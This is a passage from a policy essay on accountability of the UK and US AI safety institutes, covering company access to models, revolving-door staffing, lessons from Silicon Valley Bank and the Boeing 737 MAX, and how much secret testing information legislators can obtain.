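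The choice changes once the risk drops below 50%, so a law could help even if companies sometimes evaded it. But the same arithmetic weakens the evidence from AISI's publications. With a 60% risk, the institute would still publish any finding worth more than 6 points, so it would publish its most serious findings and withhold those of moderate importance. AISI's report on Mythos 5 shows that it will publish something serious, but not whether it has withheld many lesser criticisms.

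The example may overstate the loss from retaliation, because an institute works with several companies. If its 10 tests were spread evenly over five companies, a quarrel with one would put only two tests at risk. The expected loss would be 1.2 points, and the institute would publish even without a legal right. The original figures hold only if the other companies would also withdraw, or if nearly all the valuable tests depended on one company.

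Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to criticism. If there were already a 50% chance that the White House would stop the tests, and publishing criticism raised it to 60%, the criticism would add only 10 percentage points to the risk. Such government pressure could leave AISI with fewer models to test, but also with less reason to soften its criticism of them.

A developer that wants to reassure customers or ministers has reason to tolerate criticism, because a test by a body that has never found fault with anyone would do little to reassure them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, as the news about Mythos 5.1 spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic evidently saw some value in a reviewer that had examined a competitor's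 failures. Critical testers therefore have some protection, but a company that can choose among several testers does not need AISI in particular.

Companies often fix a fault after a private warning. If that achieves most of the safety benefit, publication adds less, and the institute may reasonably decide that publishing isn't worth an argument with the company. Legislators lose out even when this works well for safety, because they don't hear about the fault or how long the company took to fix it.

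A legal right would also protect some kinds of access better than others. It could require a company to provide its model by a certain date, but it could not secure the candour that defenders of the voluntary system value. A company annoyed by a critical report could comply fully with the law and still make the next test much less informative.

### What full access achieved at Silicon Valley Bank

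Bank supervision can go wrong even when examiners have guaranteed access. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a legal right to its records and could question its managers. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

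Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the Fed's own examiners, published seven weeks after the bank failed. Examiners already knew about many of the bank's problems. It had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk and were planning to lower its rating for this when it collapsed. The review concluded that they had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

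The bank could not have shut these examiners out, so fear of losing access cannot explain their caution. Staff told the review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Barr attributed this partly to a change in Federal Reserve policy and to looser rules that followed a law Congress passed in 2018. In the invented example's terms, the risk of losing the tests was close to zero, but the examiners' superiors had lowered the value of speaking up. If publishing were worth only half a point to an institute's staff, they would stay silent even with the 10% risk that remains under the legal right.

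One bank's failure does not show that access is useless. Examiners needed access to make their 31 findings, and nobody can count the failures that examiners prevented at other banks. The examiners had enforcement powers, which AISI lacks. With a right of access, AISI would therefore know more and have one less reason to hold back, but ministers could still discourage it from pressing a company, and a company could still ignore its advice.

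Congress could not have judged the examiners' work at the time, because their findings were confidential until the bank failed. Supervisors keep such findings secret partly because publishing them could start a run on a bank, a danger AI developers do not face. Parliament could ask AISI how many serious findings each company has left unresolved, and for how long, without asking for any detail that would help an attacker.

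## Can an institute staffed from the industry stay independent of it?

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had all the access they needed, but the attitudes around them made them slow to act. AI safety institutes could have a similar problem, because many of their testers used to work for the companies whose models they test, and some will probably go back. Writers on regulation call this movement the revolving door.

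### How the dependence works

AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to the New York Times article on the institute. That is generous for the civil service, but many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay.

Turnover among ordinary staff is hard to establish, but AISI's leadership changed quickly in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung also gave up their full-time posts. None of the three is known to have joined a company whose models AISI tests.

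Politicians and advisers have moved from government to AI companies more visibly. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment covered in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). Matt Clifford, his representative at the Bletchley Park summit, joined Anthropic a year later. CAISI also recruits from AI companies, but The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department replaced its incoming director, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, while he was still joining.

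Testers also rely on company engineers to explain odd results. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, so they have few ways to check what an engineer tells them.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that officials can adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or mix with them socially. This cultural capture can happen without anyone offering a job or a favour.

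Irving has described something similar in himself. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was about to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take" and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks groupthink helps keep the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range. So a former insider can change his mind, but Irving was one of AISI's research directors, and then its chief scientist, while his views were changing.

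### What former insiders know and what they want

Defenders of hiring from industry say that outsiders would not know what to ask. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows that a company keeps many intermediate versions of it, that small changes to a model's tools can greatly affect its test score, and that the company has probably run tests with unflattering results. An official without that background might accept the score in the launch announcement.

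Critics reply that former insiders also bring the companies' assumptions, for instance that a model will be released and that the tester's job is to improve it first. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, cites a warning by Araujo and colleagues that close work with companies risks capture and reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. Some former employees may still own shares in their old company or hope to return to it.

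Whether the hope of a job at an AI company makes officials softer on it depends on why the company would hire them. Officials have a reason to show their skill by being tough if that is what the company wants, but a reason to be agreeable if it wants their contacts in government. AI companies want people who can break safeguards, so a young red-teamer at AISI may do best by exposing flaws in theirs. The incentive to be tough is probably weaker for senior officials and policy staff, whose contacts are worth more.

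*A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) models the prospect of a job paid in shares as a financial option. The official's gain from leaving is αV − K, or zero if that is negative, where V is the company's value, α is the share of it in the pay package, and K is what the official gives up by leaving. In an example with invented numbers, an official could expect 0.001% of a company worth $100 billion, or $1 million, and would give up $800,000 to take the job, for a gain of $200,000. If the company doubles in value, the gain rises sixfold to $1.2 million. If its value halves, the shares are worth only $500,000, so the official doesn't leave and loses nothing.

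An official who might later work for an AI company benefits from whatever raises the company's value, and can even benefit from greater risk. This is theory rather than a measurement of how officials behave, and a single tester's report would rarely change the value of a large AI company. But the theory helps explain why a future job can matter even when nobody has offered one.

### What studies of other agencies found

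The best evidence of tougher conduct by regulatory staff comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been more aggressive while at the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% increase in the likelihood of charging the chief executive in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases.

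The lawyers seem to have used hard cases to advertise their skill. But some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also could not cover cases that the SEC never brought, where a lenient lawyer would have had the most freedom.

Another study of the SEC looked at people arriving from industry. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee on more than 250 accountants who reviewed companies' financial statements. Teams with no link to the company's auditor flagged errors 32% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% when a reviewer had once worked for that auditor. These reviewers also asked fewer questions. The bias was strongest in their first three to five years, and Toynbee suspects it is unconscious. DeHaan and colleagues had found no such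 difference among lawyers who came from private firms, though in a fairly small sample.

Patent examiners also seem to favour future employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* finds that they grant significantly more patents to firms that later hire them, and that the effect is strongest when firms are recruiting. According to a Cato Institute summary, examiners were also lenient towards other firms near the one that hired them. This suggests that they were trying to please possible employers where they wanted to live, since friendship with one company would be a weaker explanation for the wider leniency.

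*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees. Limits on what officials may do after leaving government apply only above a certain salary, and an unusual number of salaries fall just below it. Some officials apparently accept lower pay to avoid these limits. According to Charles-Cadogan, the paper estimated that 49% of regulators respond to these incentives in agencies with broad regulatory powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries. These regulators also began fewer enforcement actions.

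Together, the studies suggest that officials are toughest when future employers can watch them work and softest when nobody can see what they let pass. None tested this directly, and none concerned a body without regulatory powers. If this holds for AISI, a committee looking for bias would learn more by asking which tests the institute considered and dropped, and who decided to drop them, than by examining its published attacks on safeguards.

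### How the FAA missed the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of American airliner. It has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer pays them, but they act for the FAA when they confirm that part of an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

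The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018 and again on 10 March 2019, false readings triggered the software repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The crashes, off Indonesia and in Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

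After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. It reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated wrongly, and that he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

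In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The House investigators blamed conflicts of interest in the delegation system and pressure to keep to Boeing's schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Congress had some responsibility too. Less than four weeks before the first crash, President Trump signed a law in which Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more.

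### The 2020 reforms and what followed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each new manufacturer employee who will act on its behalf, and can fine companies whose managers interfere with these employees. The act also limits the revolving door. For example, for a year after joining the FAA, a supervisor may not help oversee a manufacturer that was their previous employer.

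The act required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegation unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs, and the panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

The panel's concern about interference was justified. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The law gave the FAA a way to punish such pressure but had not ended it.

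Other evidence since 2024 is less direct. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, whereas MCAS was one of design and certification. The inspector general reported in October 2024 that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was ineffective, which suggests that rules on delegation could not compensate for weak supervision.

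### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The FAA has detailed standards for airliners, including how rare a catastrophic failure must be. It can refuse to certify an aircraft that falls short, or ground the fleet if a fault appears later. AISI and CAISI have no agreed standard for a safe model, and developers do not need their approval to release one.

The institutes test models themselves, and the company engineers who answer their questions do not sign anything on the government's behalf. The Boeing employees who did certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA were more like the licensed private verifiers that some American bills propose, although a verifier would work for a firm separate from the developer. The MAX case is therefore a stronger warning about that proposed system than about AISI today.

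The case does apply now in one respect, because a developer can change a model after AISI has tested it, just as Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had begun assessing it. A former industry insider might guess that this had happened, but requiring developers to tell the testers about any material change would be safer.

### Rules on shares, former employers and temporary staff

Shareholdings are the easiest conflict of interest for legislators to deal with, because shares can be disclosed and sold. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, held stakes in several AI companies when he became AISI's first chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and two other companies within the institute's scope. He was paid the shares' value as of June 2023, when he took the post, so he gained nothing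 from later increases. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion early that year and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to the New York Times article. Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

That declaration covers only the chair. A member of the technical staff who used to work for a developer could have a larger personal stake in a test result than the chair does. Publishing every employee's finances would be intrusive, but Parliament could ask how many of AISI's testers hold shares in companies they test, and whether any have had to sell them.

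Selling shares does not change how someone thinks, so the SEC study of accountants supports a cooling-off period for new staff. Reviewers had only a 3% chance of being assigned a company their old firm audited in their first year, but a 25% chance in their second, and their bias lasted for several years. AISI could keep a former OpenAI employee off OpenAI's models for three years and let them test Anthropic's or Google's in the meantime. This would sometimes be inconvenient because there are so few specialists, but the institute could still ask the employee for technical explanations.

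Cooling-off periods on departure are harder to design. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that American revolving-door law mainly restricts former officials from trying to influence their old colleagues. It would do little about a tester who left CAISI for a purely technical job at a developer. A ban on such jobs would be stronger but might put off good recruits. According to Drexel LeBow's summary of the payroll study, tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to government by an estimated 0.14% only. That figure probably understates the effect on an AI safety institute, because it covers federal employees generally, few of whom turned down millions of dollars to work in government.

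Temporary staff can avoid many of these controls. openDemocracy's investigation *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* found that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had placed senior staff in DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time. Faculty, a British AI company, had also placed someone there. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme and then lent them back to do their old job.

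The final section of Senate bill S. 3952 would address this problem by limiting what temporary fellows may do. The bill defines these fellows to include contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Each fellow, along with the head of the agency, would have to certify that the fellow would not perform functions that only government should perform. The agency's inspector general would report to Congress every year on how many fellows there were, what they did and who paid them. The bill would also double the number of specially paid technical experts NIST may hire, from 15 to 30, which would reduce the need for temporary staff.

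### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

In September 2026 British committees tested how well such controls work for a senior appointment. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research and does not test models for the government. On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to a senior international role. He planned to keep both jobs. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons. She asked what assessment officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (staying out of the relevant decisions).

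Clifford decided to resign as ARIA's chair on 6 September. The science minister's reply (McDonald, 2026) shows that officials had known about his Anthropic job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August. He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and was not to use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic, though the company said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions between them.

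In an earlier appointment, Clifford had accepted special conditions on any financial interests in AI companies, according to the UK government. Yet when he took a senior job at an AI company, officials thought recusal was enough. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few decisions, but if much of an agency's research involves AI, a chair who stays out of every relevant discussion has little left to do.

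Clifford decided to leave ARIA within days of public criticism, a result the official process had not produced in a month. Onwurah's letter may not have been the only thing that changed his mind, and he said he did not want the new role to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could make no new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

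The committees still learned of the arrangement only after officials had approved it. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation. He asked ministers to publish the conflict assessment and to say whether they would review the rules on moves to technology companies. McDonald described the safeguards and ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts, but did not say which conflicts would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Parliament could require ministers to notify the relevant committee, and describe the proposed safeguards, before a senior official at a body such as AISI or ARIA takes an outside job with an AI company. Members could then object before the official had chosen between the two posts.

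## How much can legislators be told?

Members of Parliament could object to Matt Clifford's second job because it had become public. When a company withholds a model, or leaves a fault that AISI found unfixed, MPs may not know unless someone tells them. Officials have four common reasons not to: the information may be a trade secret, it may help an attacker, the institute may have promised to keep it confidential, or it may be part of officials' advice to ministers.

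All four can justify keeping something from the public. They are weaker grounds for keeping it from a few members sitting in private.

### Four reasons for secrecy

A developer could lose a great deal of money if a competitor learned how it had trained a model or when it planned to release the next one. The company knows best which details are valuable, so in practice it decides which to mark as confidential, and it has little reason to mark too few. But a competitor gains little from learning that AISI tested a model already on sale, and developers sometimes publish that themselves. In July 2026 Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI's evaluations were "present in the safety cards", the documents that companies issue with new models (*Oral evidence*, 2026). A committee meeting in private would seldom need to know a training method, but it might need to know that a company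 had refused to explain one to the testers.

Security is a better reason to withhold findings. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous in anyone's hands, and members can do their job without it. They need to know that testers found such a method, how serious it was, and whether the company had dealt with it before release. In Britain, AISI and its ministers decide case by case what to withhold, while American officials can classify the material. The danger tends to pass. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that CAISI reported in 2025 within one business day, and secrecy protected users much less after that. Officials who withhold a finding could set a date to reconsider.

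Promises to companies are the weakest of the four, because the government chooses what to promise. The British government's Model Services Contract, which departments use for large purchases, lets them disclose a supplier's confidential information to Parliament and its committees. AISI could ask developers to accept the same term. A company might reasonably worry about leaks. In 1999 Ernie Ross, a Labour member, resigned from the Foreign Affairs Committee after passing its draft report to the Foreign Office. The risk of leaks is a reason to show the most valuable material to fewer people, but it hardly applies to a list of released models. Members also can't count on company insiders to tell them what the government doesn't. According to the Society for Computers and Law, former employees told the business committee that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising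 concerns.

Ministers decide whether to release their officials' advice. The usual argument for withholding it is that officials would be less frank if they expected it to be published, and that the opposition would use it to set officials against their minister. This argument applies to a recommendation such as "the government should legislate", but much less to a test result, which is a finding of fact. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government at first withheld the papers of its scientific advisory group, SAGE. It began publishing the group's minutes in May 2020, and the scientists continued to give advice.

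### What Parliament heard in 2026

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, he promised to "continue to update both Houses" on its work (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*). In January 2026, Narayan refused to say whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, but added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. In February another member asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, refused on the same grounds on 5 March, this time without mentioning the aim to publish.

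A blanket refusal can be sensible. If ministers confirmed every test that had taken place and declined to comment on the rest, anyone could work out which companies had said no. Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny their operations for the same reason. But this works only if ministers keep to it, and they did not:

- On 16 June the minister answering in a House of Lords exchange said that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release.
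- On 8 July Narayan told the business committee that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not mention xAI or Meta.
- In September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra.
- In October Narayan named Gemini among the models under test.

LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports the Cabinet Office's remark about Astra and an exchange at Prime Minister's Questions. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about the report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from AISI. In the reply LBC quotes, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also be a source of solutions, but did not say whether the report was true. A month later, LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described Narayan's announcement about Gemini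 as the reversal of a White House ban, which ministers had never confirmed.

Ministers could evidently name a model without harming a company or national security. They named models when AISI had access to them and mostly kept quiet when it did not. The exception was Henry de Zoete's September letter about Mythos 5.1. No obvious harm followed the letter, and AISI was testing new models from at least one developer the next month.

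The July hearing also showed how much a list of models would leave out. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member, said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had lacked the time to produce more than interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee more detail. Both could have been right, because AISI can evaluate a model without testing the version that customers receive.

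That month the committee also asked for a meeting, a request AISI left unconfirmed for almost two months. In the letter of 7 September, Byrne told de Zoete that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. He demanded a reply by 15 September, copied the letter to Narayan, and wrote that this was not how the committee expected public institutions to work with Parliament. De Zoete gave evidence about three months after the first request.

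The National Cyber Security Centre answered a different committee more quickly. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to it about frontier models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and it replied on 16 July (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). A letter takes less arranging than a meeting, and the centre was not changing departments. But the centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so it has at least as much to keep secret as AISI. The committee did not publish the letters until 2 September.

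Parliament got its fullest view of AISI's advice on 30 November, when the institute published its warning letter at Burnham's request. The full text gave members more to question him about than the extracts he had read to the Liaison Committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI had written that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. LBC's account of the extracts Burnham read aloud does not include that passage.

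Advice to a prime minister rarely becomes public within days. This letter also supported the international agreement Burnham proposed at the same hearing, so its release is weak evidence of what would happen to advice a prime minister disliked.

### Civil servants speak for their ministers

AISI is part of a government department, so its staff give evidence under the Osmotherly Rules, currently set out in the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Officials appear "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". They may explain what a policy is, why the government adopted it and how well it has worked, but should avoid discussing alternatives or what they advised. If members press them, officials should refer the question to the minister.

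A committee could therefore ask de Zoete whether AISI's testers broke a model's safeguards, and he could answer if ministers agreed. If it asked whether he had urged ministers to oppose the model's release, he would be expected to decline. Officials who are unsure whether to withhold something a committee has requested must consult the minister, who decides and must defend the decision.

The rules favour openness in principle. Officials should not withhold anything that the government would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act. But this guarantees a committee no more than any member of the public could get. The act also has exemptions for national security, commercial interests, policy advice and information supplied in confidence, which cover all four reasons for secrecy.

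If a committee asks for a particular official, ministers should normally agree, though they can propose someone else or offer to come themselves. The committee can insist and ask the House of Commons to enforce an order to attend. Even then, the official would remain under the minister's instructions, so the committee could not compel a full answer.

The Osmotherly Rules are the government's own, and Parliament has never endorsed them (Institute for Government, *The updated guidance on the Osmotherly Rules*). In 2012 Sir Alan Beith, then chair of the Liaison Committee, said the government should not make rules that might restrict Parliament's work (Chambers 2012, *Select committee chairs reject rules on quizzing civil servants*). The government issued a new version in 2014, the latest listed on the guidance's official page, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).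 The Cabinet Office, which wrote the rules, is now also AISI's parent department.

That version made a useful exception for the officials in charge of the government's largest projects. They answer to committees for their own decisions in carrying out a project. They can also reveal when a minister or another official intervened and affected its cost or timetable, and what they advised about the change. Ministers could give AISI's director the same status for testing. The director would still leave policy to ministers but could tell a committee that a minister had cut short a test or held up a report.

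Committees have sweeping formal powers to send for "persons, papers and records". The Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* describes the power to summon people as unqualified, except that a committee cannot usually summon a member of either House or anyone who is overseas. The overseas exception is especially important for AI because most of the people who build frontier models live in the United States. When a Commons committee investigated Facebook, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not appear before it. But in November 2018 an American software executive who held internal Facebook documents from a lawsuit visited London. Parliamentary officials went to his hotel and ordered him to hand over the documents, and the committee later published many of them.

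Only the whole House can punish someone who refuses, and its punishments are mild. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, ignored an order to give evidence to the same committee in 2018. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

The House can also order ministers to produce papers, including advice. In December 2018 it found the government in contempt for failing to publish its full legal advice on the Brexit agreement, and ministers released the advice the next day. The government had no majority of its own at the time. A government with a secure majority can usually vote down a motion for such papers, so it could keep AISI's advice private unless enough of its own members rebelled.

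### Congress and the unpublished framework

Members of Congress have stronger powers, but in 2026 some of the best-placed members had to request information by letter. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without disclosing its security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Six days later members of the House asked the department for an explanation by 26 June. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they said they would welcome a briefing and, if necessary, a classified meeting.

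Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, after the government had lifted the restrictions following 18 days of private negotiation (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". Allowing an annex is sensible because officials then cannot use one secret detail to justify withholding the whole answer.

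The nine questions were mostly about how the administration makes decisions, and very little in the answers would help an attacker. The senators wanted to know which standards and legal powers officials used, what CAISI and the other agencies did, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials kept a record when they informally told a company to change its model. Without such a record, neither Congress nor a court could later establish what the government had demanded.

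One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He already sees some of the government's most secret material. But all five belong to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena by themselves.

The day they wrote, the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework required by the June executive order, but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the method of measuring cyber capabilities and the threshold for covering a model, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require the framework to be published, and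 the administration planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The companies knew more than the public, but less than one might expect. They had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House showed the framework to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph it, so the companies were largely working from memory. Its sources also said that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents, and that the definition of a covered model was still unclear. Much of the rest of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access,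 according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Hiding the exact threshold may be justified, since a developer could design a model to stay just below it. There seems to be much less reason to keep Congress from knowing which agency receives a model, how long the agency may keep it, or what happens when officials and the company disagree.

### What intelligence committees can see

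Both countries already have legislators who examine secret work in private. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. Committee members are "notified persons" under the Official Secrets Act, so it is an offence for them to disclose what they learn. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a secretary of state vetoes disclosure.

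The committee sends each report to the prime minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can require it to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The published version usually marks removals with asterisks, so readers at least know that text is missing.

Access on these terms has not prevented serious failures. In 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they risked torture. Its report on a second inquiry, *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition: 2001–2010* (2018), identified 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations. The committee ended that inquiry early because Theresa May's government would not let it question many of the officers involved.

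The prime minister's control over publication can also delay reports. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia, which dealt partly with foreign interference in British politics. He did not clear it before that December's general election, and it came out in July 2020.

The committee also doesn't fully control its own staff. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, complained that the Cabinet Office had too much control over them, although the committee oversees part of that department. The committee had also complained for years that ministers were moving security work into ordinary departments without extending its remit to cover that work, a description that fits AISI well.

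The American committees are better staffed, with dozens of aides. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations exposed serious abuses by the intelligence agencies. Members have access to secrets because they hold elected office, but their staff need security clearances. By law the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures, so members do not have to guess what to ask.

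Presidents have sometimes met this duty in a way that made the information almost useless. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few senior members about its warrantless surveillance programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chair of the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult his staff, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. If AISI briefed a member of Parliament alone about a dangerous model, that member would be in much the same position.

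Members who do understand a secret may be unable to use it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing classified information. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

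The Senate committee's investigation of torture by the CIA went further than either British inquiry. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages, but had to do so in a building the CIA provided. The agency removed documents it had already supplied and later searched computers the staff were using. Its director, John Brennan, apologised in 2014. The committee then argued with the administration for months over how much of the report's summary to black out, and published the summary that December. Most of the report, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, is still secret.

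This record supports a duty to inform a committee without waiting for questions, and giving members cleared staff. It also counts against sending everything to a closed committee. AISI needs less secrecy than a spy agency because it has no informants whose lives depend on secrecy, and many of its findings are harmless to publish once a company fixes the fault. Most of what members need could therefore be public.

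### A specimen reporting duty

The table below is an illustration, not taken from any bill, and assumes that an institute reports to its legislature every six months. Its rows go well beyond the reporting clauses in the American bills. The row on refusals follows the Commons science committee's 2024 request that the government name companies that refused access and publish their reasons.

| Subject | Public report | Confidential annex |
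|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Each released model, its developer, and whether testing began before release | Models not yet on sale |
| Models refused | The developer, the model and the reason given, once the model is on sale | Refusals still under negotiation, and any request by a foreign government |
| Access time | Days of testing before release, and how many of them were with safeguards off | Differences between the tested and released versions, and technical questions the company declined to answer |
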